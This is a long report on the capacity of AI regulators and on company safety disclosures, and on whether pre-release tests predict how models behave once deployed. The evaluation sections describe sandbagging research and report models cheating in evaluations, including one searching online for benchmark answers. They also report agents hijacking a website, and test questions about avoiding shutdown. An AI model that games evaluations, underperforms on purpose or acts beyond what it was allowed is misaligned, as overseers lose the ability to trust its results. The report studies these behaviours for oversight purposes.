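The EU AI Office has the widest legal powers over frontier developers of any Western regulator, and it has grown slowly. Euronews (2024) reported a plan for about 100 staff, with no extra money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027. About six months before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, an opinion piece in the European Business Review counted around 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on implementing the AI Act.

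In 2026, before the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández quotes her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The total is a poor measure of enforcement capacity because the office also has units for robotics, health and "AI for societal good", according to the Commission's organisation chart.

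Staff counts for the safety unit, which evaluates models, differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 in late July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a September *New York Times* report of about 40. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit just before enforcement began.

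The EU's AI Office may get more staff. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was expanding by 38. The Commission's own call for applicants offers about 40 contract posts over 2027, if the budget allows. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox.

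Forty more staff would bring the two units to about 111. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Both targets come from people who want stronger enforcement, and it is hard to say how many staff would be enough. If a dozen companies have models with systemic risk, 40 specialists come to three or four per company. That could be enough to read the companies' reports and ask good questions, especially now that the Commission can demand answers. It is probably too few to also run independent evaluations, since major developers release a new model every two or three months.

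Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, though it has no AI law to enforce. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a September 2025 article in Transformer, reported that the institute employed around 250 people that August, about 90 of them technical. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, the British science and technology department (DSIT) put the technical staff at over 100 and said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models.

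The next table compares money. The EU figures come from Transformer, and the British figures come from DSIT's research spending plans and the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an undated job advertisement.

| Body | Budget | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million (reported September 2025) | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year to 2029–30 | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 |
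| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024, for its predecessor | Just under $200,000 at most on the standard federal scale |

The British plan keeps funding flat in cash terms after the first cut, so inflation will reduce what the money buys while models become more numerous and more expensive to test.

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. There is less public information about its capacity. Congress allowed $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, less than a tenth of the £100 million with which the British institute began. The centre can draw on experts elsewhere in the federal government, including weapons experts with security clearances, so its own staff and budget understate the expertise available to it.

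California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Under SB 53 it receives AI companies' confidential risk summaries and incident reports, and AB 1 would let it suspend a training run. Emergency managers are used to acting fast on incomplete reports, which would help them decide whether to suspend a run. But the agency's overall size doesn't indicate how many of its staff could find the weak point in a developer's risk assessment. AB 1's embedded evaluators would bring much of that skill from outside the agency.

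### What officials report about their own skills

Most surveys of officials cover the skills government needs to use AI, which differ from the skills needed to oversee frontier AI. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023, and 70 percent of the 87 that replied described skills as a barrier to adopting AI. Von Knebel likewise reports that a majority of public-sector professionals cite a lack of skills as an obstacle to implementing AI. A tax office's failure to hire data engineers is weak evidence about the AI Office's ability to judge a test for whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

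Researchers surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. This survey is somewhat more relevant because it also covered views on regulation. Most respondents supported government oversight of AI, but many felt underprepared and poorly informed when making decisions about it. However, local officials do not supervise frontier developers, and the few hundred people who do are much more specialised.

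People are also poor judges of their own skill. In 2014 the psychologists Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses that compared self-ratings with measured performance, and found an average correlation of 0.29, which means self-ratings account for about 8 percent of the variation in performance. Institutions also have reason to shade what they report, whether to win a bigger budget by reporting a shortage or to deny one when a minister faces a hostile question in parliament.

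Recruitment records are less open to bias than survey answers. Applications for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, whose work includes evaluating models, closed in December 2024. The post was still empty in September 2025, and so was the post of head of the safety unit. By the end of July 2026 the office had an adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, but it had written much of its approach to frontier models without one.

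A practical test would be even better. A government could give its officials a real system card with one important fact removed, such as the number of attempts, and count how many ask for the missing fact.

### Hiring, borrowing and sharing experts

Higher pay is the most obvious remedy, and Britain has gone furthest in offering it. The AI Security Institute adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil-service pay. At the top grade, a £70,395 allowance nearly doubles the £74,605 base salary. The institute has recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Technical staff at leading AI companies can still easily earn pay packages of $1 million or more, according to Transformer. That is at least five times the institute's maximum.

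The AI Office has less room to compete for staff. Its pay scales are rigid, it can hire only EU citizens, and candidates take other jobs during the months it needs to process an application. The new contracts last one year at first and six at most. At least two people left the office for the British institute in 2025, so some of the experts a government attracts with higher pay come from other governments.

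Regulators hired from an AI developer may still own its shares or hope to return. Von Knebel cites mixed evidence on whether this makes them lenient. Some studies find that industry prefers to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness signals competence. Other research finds that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more favourable to industry in their final year in office. A compulsory gap before the next job would reduce the temptation to favour industry but also put off recruits, especially in Brussels, where contract staff know from the start that they will have to leave. Making staff sell their shares and keeping them off their former employer's cases would have fewer drawbacks.

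Governments could fund this with fees from developers, as the United States does for much of its drug review. Von Knebel associates those fees with faster approvals and with more drugs that regulators later withdrew for safety reasons.

Secondments bring in people who would never give up an industry career. Canada's exchange programme aims to place 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields in the public service, and Singapore also sends civil servants into companies. In frontier AI, a secondee from one developer might see a rival's secrets and then return to their employer. Excluding secondees from every case involving their own company or a competitor would prevent this, but there are so few developers that they would have hardly any useful work left. Secondees from universities, security agencies or banking supervision are easier to use. In all these cases, the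 regulator loses the secondees' knowledge when they leave unless they have trained permanent staff.

Fellowships work similarly, but a charity often pays. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in the US Congress and federal agencies. *Politico* reported in 2023 that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had close ties to leading AI companies and a strong interest in catastrophic risk, and critics saw the funding as a way to steer policy. Defenders of these fellowships reply that the host office chooses the fellow and directs the work. That is a fair answer about any one fellow, but it doesn't settle whether a single funder should fund so much of a legislature's expertise.

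Scientific panels are cheaper and quicker to set up, and the EU now has one with 60 independent experts. Christoph explains that the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, and that the office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. A panel's membership can affect its advice. Von Knebel recounts that the EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. The AI Act addresses this by requiring members of the new panel to be independent of AI providers. That requirement narrows the choice of members, and Christoph considers the pool of independent people able to assess frontier models even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

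A shared technical unit lets many departments use the same specialists, so regulators do not each have to compete for their own. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, which informs policymakers across the British government and in allied governments. The EU's smaller version is its cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Anthropic offered the agency access to Mythos.

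The British institute depends on developers' consent for access before release, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. Its defenders can answer that developers speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine them. Both points seem right. A sensible arrangement would give a separate regulator the power to compel access if a company refuses the scientists. The institute could then publish an unwelcome result without risking its work.

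### Rules that depend on missing tools

Hiring more experts does not make a rule enforceable if the technique needed to enforce it does not exist. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research and found many such rules. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers to report models above its compute threshold, but officials had no way to verify whether a company was training a large model. The Act also requires evaluation by state-of-the-art methods, but for many kinds of risk nobody had yet designed an evaluation, and researchers were unsure how far to trust those that existed. Outsiders without access to a model's inner workings had few ways to find out what was in its training data.

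Reuel and colleagues warned that badly prepared requirements could burden researchers and favour large companies without making any product safer. They wanted more technical research aimed at regulators' needs, and more technical people in government.

Testing has advanced the most since then. The British institute publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which DSIT calls an international reference point. METR's time horizons now give officials a common measure of models' abilities. The European Code of Practice has turned some of the Act's general wording into steps and deadlines. But models quickly become too capable for existing tests to measure, as Mythos Preview did.

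Progress on verifying training is much less visible, and even SB 27 would rely at first on companies' own figures. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the main American documents in the comparison, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

A rule can be worth keeping even if the tool it depends on does not exist yet, because a legal duty can create demand for that tool. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts in car emissions that manufacturers did not yet know how to make, and catalytic converters came into general use within a few years. But officials could already measure exhaust emissions, so they could tell whether the new technology worked. AI regulators often lack comparable measuring tools.

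### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) say the public sector is unlikely to build these tools, and propose paying private firms to do it. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low number of accidents. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve those outcomes, and require AI companies to buy services from one of them. The private regulators would write the detailed requirements, monitor compliance, penalise violations and compete for clients. One that regulates banks, for instance, could use its own software to sample transactions and check the banks' AI systems automatically. A private regulator could hold licences in several countries.

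Private regulators could pay market salaries, which makes them attractive to a government short of experts. Elected politicians would still decide how much risk is acceptable, which Hadfield and Clark consider an advantage over leaving the choice to industry standards bodies. Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark with Anthropic when they made the proposal. California moved partly in this direction in 2026 with SB 813, its law on outside verifiers.

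Companies would choose and pay their own regulator, which creates a conflict of interest. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent, because bond issuers pay for most ratings. Von Knebel describes how the agencies also lobbied for an official designation from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that kept competitors out, creating an oligopoly that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments write rules to protect competition and integrity. A private regulator would also have a reason to be strict if it could lose its licence for lax supervision.

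That incentive works when bad outcomes are frequent enough to count, as with fraud or biased hiring. It is much weaker for catastrophes. If a careless private regulator leaves a 2 percent chance of disaster each year and a careful one leaves 0.5 percent, the careless one has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster for five years, and the careful one about 98 percent. The government could not tell them apart by results, so it would have to examine their methods, which takes the same knowledge as examining a developer's. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach will not suit every circumstance. It would save the most expertise in an industry with thousands of companies and a few private regulators, but frontier AI has only a few developers.

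## What company documents disclose

Officials and licensed private firms that oversee a developer usually start with documents the developer wrote about itself. These documents cost little to produce and need not delay a release, but they are useful only if they contain what a reader needs to check the company's claims. Several studies have measured how often they contain this information.

### From datasheets to risk reports

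*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed documenting the datasets that train AI the way electronic components are documented, with a sheet describing their characteristics and recommended uses. The people who create a dataset would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses to avoid. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, extended the idea to finished models. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down the program's error rates by age and gender, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

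Both formats work best for a model with a single use. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its safety depends partly on the filters and instructions around it. Developers therefore started publishing system cards, which cover the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. That September, Anthropic published its first safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. The newest format is the risk report, in which a developer makes its case for how much danger its models pose overall, given its safeguards. A risk report need not be tied to a release, so it can cover models that only the company's staff use.

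The developer writes all of the following documents, and anyone can read the published versions.

| Public document | When the developer writes it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | When it creates or shares a dataset | Purpose, sources, collection, cleaning, suitable uses |
| Model card | At release | Intended uses, training and test data, results by group, limits |
| System card | At or near release | Tests of abilities and safety, outside testing, safeguards |
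| Safety framework | Before the models it governs, with later revisions | Risks covered, limits, required safeguards, who decides |
| Risk report | At intervals | Threats, evidence, safeguards, judgement of overall risk |
| EU training-data summary | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Types and main sources of data, websites crawled, handling of copyright |

Only the last of these has a compulsory template. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the template requires less detail about licensed data, and that a company must post the summary on its website and wherever it publicly distributes the model.

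### Documents for regulators

Some documents that companies write under the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice are not public. The AI Office sees a model's technical documentation only if it asks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Restricted document | Who receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Architecture and number of parameters; design choices; origin and selection of training data; compute and energy used; for models with systemic risk, also test methods, results and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour |
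| Information for other businesses | Companies that build on the model | Abilities, limits, what they need to integrate it |
| Code of Practice model report | AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market | How the model behaves; why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind; test results with sample inputs and outputs; safeguards; outside evaluators' reports |

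Companies send the model report to the AI Office without being asked. The technical documentation contains more about training, but the Office receives it only on request, so an official first needs a reason to look at that model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 items of information, with one point for each item adequately disclosed. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

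The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were also much more open about some subjects than others.

| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for people building on or using the model | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Abilities | 40% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% |
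| Risks | 32% |
| Compute, hardware and environmental impact | 26% |
| Data on how people use the model | 25% |
| Size and composition of training data | 15% |

Companies are most open about how customers should use a model and least open about how they made it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing data, compute and other inputs to development. Only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training run. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

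Wan and colleagues also found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most, which are the models regulators might most want to know about. IBM, by contrast, put the total cost of one of its small Granite models at $10 million, far less than a frontier model costs.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. The 2024 edition also covered only companies that submitted reports. In 2025, the seven companies that submitted reports averaged about 54 and the six that did not averaged about 25, so much of the fall comes from adding companies that did not cooperate. Unwillingness to cooperate is also a sign of less openness, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports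 that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years also lost points, including Meta, which had described the training data for Llama 3 in detail and lost 29 points.

The index measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true or the model is safe. It covers models that were current in May 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or California's SB 53 applied, so it is good evidence of what companies disclose when disclosure is mostly voluntary, but it can't show how much those laws have changed disclosure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI, such as those for fairness and privacy.

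Regulators with few staff might use an AI agent to search for company disclosures. Wan and colleagues did this for the index's six uncooperative companies, alongside human researchers. On average per company, the agent found extra information on 13 items and missed information that people had found on 8. It did worst on training data and compute, which required close reading of a few long documents. It also returned irrelevant material that only an expert could recognise as irrelevant, so officials would spend less time searching but would still need expertise.

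### Checks against promises and standards

Other reviews compare companies' documents with specific commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against the safety promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Since the scores rest on public information, a zero could mean poor security or good security that the company has not disclosed.

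Safety frameworks score lower on stricter criteria. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have reached only 52 percent. Hardly any company gave a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or specified an ability that would make it pause development. The criteria go beyond what any current law requires, so a low score does not mean a company broke a rule.

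An earlier paper, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), looks more favourable to the companies. For most of the safety measures in a draft of the Code, it found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents. The two results are compatible, because a company can discuss a risk at length in its framework without committing to do anything at a particular point.

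Companies also sometimes publish these documents late or with errors. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In 2026, METR concluded that a risk report from Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### A thin entry and a useful one

Most of these scores would not reveal whether a company's account of a particular test is informative. In an invented example, a developer tests whether its model can break into simulated company networks without human help. It has decided in advance to add stronger safeguards if the model gets into 5 of the 20 networks. A thin entry in its system card might read:

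"We evaluated the model on a range of simulated networks. It did not reach our threshold, and we consider the risk low."

A useful entry on the same test would give these facts:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Version without safeguards, from 3 May; post-training continued until 20 May |
| Networks | 20, built for this test and never published |
| Attempts | 10 per network; one success counts as a break-in |
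| Resources | Standard hacking tools and $40 of computation per attempt |
| Result | 1 network |
| Result with $400 per attempt | 3 networks |
| Human comparison | Professionals broke into 14, with two days for each |
| Limit for stronger safeguards | 5 networks |
| Known problems | A software fault ended 12 attempts early |

Both entries are accurate, but the second gives a reader enough detail to disagree with the company. Ten times as much computation raised the number of successes from one network to three, and another tenfold increase might reach the company's limit. An attempt would then cost $4,000, which a criminal group could easily afford. The sample is also small. Three successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent, a range that includes the 25 percent corresponding to the company's limit. An official could reasonably ask for a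 larger test, or for the stronger safeguards straight away. The dates also show that the company trained the model for another 17 days after producing the version that was tested.

The developer already has all these facts in its records, so writing the better entry would take little extra work. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting many such details about tests for chemical and biological risks.

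### The AI Office's first requests for information

The EU has since compared what companies volunteered with what an official wanted to know. The European Commission says its AI Office spent the year before August 2026 receiving information from the most advanced developers and holding technical discussions with them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative. On 24 August, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers, the office sent its first formal requests for information.

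Commission vice-president Virkkunen described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked some of the most advanced developers:

- how they stop people or AI from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after release

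The EU also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The copyright questions arose because many developers had published a sketchy training-data summary or none. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to those who had not published one or had ignored informal questions about copyright. This was a failure of compulsory disclosure, since the duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year, though without enforcement. But the Commission gives models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, so a missing summary was not necessarily late. The figure of 30 is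 also a poor guide to how many companies comply, because the Commission singled out those with gaps.

The safety questions are a better test of voluntary documents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. The August questions covered the same subjects, so these are probably the same requests. The Commission has not published the questions or the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had left facts out or only described them too vaguely.

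Formal questions did not settle matters quickly either. By early September, OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report about agents that had taken over a German website and used it as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that such reports must be "quite precise and accurate" about planned measures. By November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still asking for a fact as basic as the number of incidents three months after its first requests. By early December, it was preparing formal proceedings.

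A formal request gives an official more control than a voluntary document does. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to Christoph, if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model and demand access to its source code.

### Models that change

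Laws and codes require companies to update their documentation, which addresses the common objection that a model changes after it is documented. California requires a new report for each substantially changed model, and an explanation within 30 days if a company materially changes its safety framework. Signatories to the European Code must update a model report when their reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

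A scheduled update every six months could, on its own, have missed both of Fable 5's successors unless Anthropic treated each as a new model. The other triggers depend on the company recognising that a change matters. A dated list of changes to weights, tools and filters, with the last safety test after each, would help more. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies already publish some kind of change log, so this would mostly mean adding to an existing document.

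### Documents written to satisfy a form

Companies may also fill in every field without telling the reader much. Earlier editions of the transparency index gave a point for any clear description of a model's abilities, even one as broad as "text generation". Wan and colleagues came to consider such broad descriptions useless, so they now ask which abilities the developer specifically optimised in post-training.

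Penalties can make companies more careful. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million for a bad answer, and the company remains responsible even if its lawyers wrote the answer. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would have little effect on a company of that size.

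Penalties deter lies better than they deter vagueness. The thin entry about the simulated networks contains no false statement. An official could call it incomplete, but only after asking a question specific enough to show what was missing. Detailed forms would reduce this problem but would need frequent revision as tests change. Singer and colleagues treat how detailed safety frameworks should be as something California still has to decide.

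Even detailed company disclosures can be wrong. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter from several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who point out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about compute and test results.

### Secrets

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A full account of a successful attack could teach someone else to repeat it, and a description of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. Training data is commercially valuable, and details about it could help copyright holders sue. Wan and colleagues consider this legal risk one reason for companies' silence.

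Confidential filing addresses much of this objection. Developers send documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission says protects their confidentiality and integrity. An EU regulation in force since 10 August 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, includes rules on protecting confidential information when the Commission evaluates a model or considers a fine. California lets companies remove sensitive passages from published documents, but they must keep the full version for five years. They must also explain what type of information they removed and why, as far as the concerns that justified the removal allow.

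Confidential disclosure to a regulator works better for trade secrets than for security, because a regulator that holds several developers' security plans becomes an attractive target. Confidentiality also reduces the number of people who can spot a mistake. The AI Office's safety unit is small, while any researcher can read a public system card. But most test results can be published with little danger. In the simulated network example, the company could publish every row of the table and share the network designs and the records of successful attacks only with the regulator.

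## Experiments on whether tests before release predict behaviour afterwards

Even a fully reported test result helps an overseer only if the model behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. Laws that require an evaluation before release are based on the assumption that it will. Researchers have started to check this assumption by making forecasts from small tests, or before a release, and comparing them with what happened on a larger scale.

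### From a question to a score

An evaluation starts with a question about harm, such as whether a model could find security flaws in ordinary business software. Testers can't try the model on all such software, so they choose tasks to stand in for it, perhaps 200 programs with known flaws. They pick a version of the model, write its instructions and connect it to tools through a scaffold, which is software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The model attempts each task several times because its output varies. A short program can grade the attempts if the answers are easy to check; otherwise testers use a person, or another model with written marking instructions. The score is usually the share of attempts that succeeded, and the company compares it with a limit it set in advance.

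That is a test of ability. A test of behaviour uses much the same setup to find out what a model does when it has a choice, such as whether a coding assistant deletes files its user wanted to keep. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task. But how often the assistant deletes files depends on the situations the testers put it in, so a rate of 2 percent in the test could be higher or lower in use.

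### Why an ability score is a minimum

A failed attempt shows only that the model failed with the instructions, tools and computing budget it had. Someone who tries for longer may get a better result, so testers treat an ability score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most of them improved results on the relevant test more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have.

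More recent measurements show a similar pattern. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models attempt simulated attacks on computer networks. Giving a model ten times as much computation improved its performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running it needed no extra skill. Scaffolds also remain a key factor in advancing the frontier, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of the institute's findings by the trade association techUK.

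These gains affect how close to a limit a model can safely score. If the limit is 40 percent and the model scores 30, a 59 percent improvement would take it to about 48. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models, explains that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to allow safety margins for this kind of uncertainty. But a company can choose a sensible margin only if it has run the same test at several budgets to measure how fast the score rises with effort. Even then, it has to guess how much techniques that don't exist yet could raise the score.

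A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. But those models had learned a fairly simple trick, and the ability might be harder to recover from a model that was actively resisting. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, adds that developers have used models to debug the software that tests them, which would give a model with bad intentions a chance to interfere.

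Scores can also be too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's ability evaluations by exploiting flaws in the task or its surroundings instead of doing the work. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a benchmark's answers online. Evaluators can therefore treat a score as a lower bound on a model's ability only after someone has checked that the successes are genuine.

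### What a clean record proves

A popular chatbot handles far more conversations than any test can cover, which limits what even a perfect result shows. Suppose a model goes through 10,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the highest rate that would still produce such a clean run 5 percent of the time solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent. At 95 percent confidence, then, the failure rate could be anything up to about 0.03 percent. Over 100 million conversations a day, that is up to 30,000 failures daily. The real number might be zero, but nobody could tell from this test. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, testers would need about 300 million clean trials, which is three days of the model's entire traffic.

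Even the upper limit of 30,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials resemble real conversations and that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 60,000. Whether that many failures is tolerable depends on what they are. A company can survive giving 30,000 people a wrong date, but giving 30,000 people working instructions for a weapon would be a disaster.

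### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Testers can learn more from the same trials by measuring how close each one came to failing. A model that nearly always refuses a request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each request's "elicitation probability", which is its probability of drawing out a harmful answer. For most of their experiments, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without generating thousands of answers.

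Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and these rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. For large n,

log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c − k × log n

where c and k come from a line fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −log Q(n) by the same amount.

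In a made-up test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest request |
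|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.8 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.2 | 6.5% |

The test would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers, but the forecast is that the riskiest of a million requests would get a harmful answer about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Of the forecasts, 72 percent came within a factor of ten of that value. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, the share was 86 percent.

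These forecasts are useful but rough. The typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they falsely reassure people.

The same researchers also gave a Claude model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest chance of picking the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad option the likelier choice. Those are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence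 of what an agent does over hours of work.

The experiments checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test used, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would be far too expensive. The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source. That would not hold for real attackers, who change their wording when an attempt fails.

A successor, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), applies a related idea to questions the testers have not seen. If F is the share of test questions whose risk stays below some level, the chance that at least one of n new questions goes above it is

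1 − Fⁿ

If F is 99.9 percent and there are 1,000 new questions, the formula gives a risk of 63 percent. The researchers took 7,725 questions (309 originals, each in 25 versions), used 30 percent of them to forecast the risk from the other 70 percent, and found the formula reliable at several levels of harm. But that second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, so this was a much easier forecast than the ones Jones and colleagues attempted.

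### Replaying real conversations

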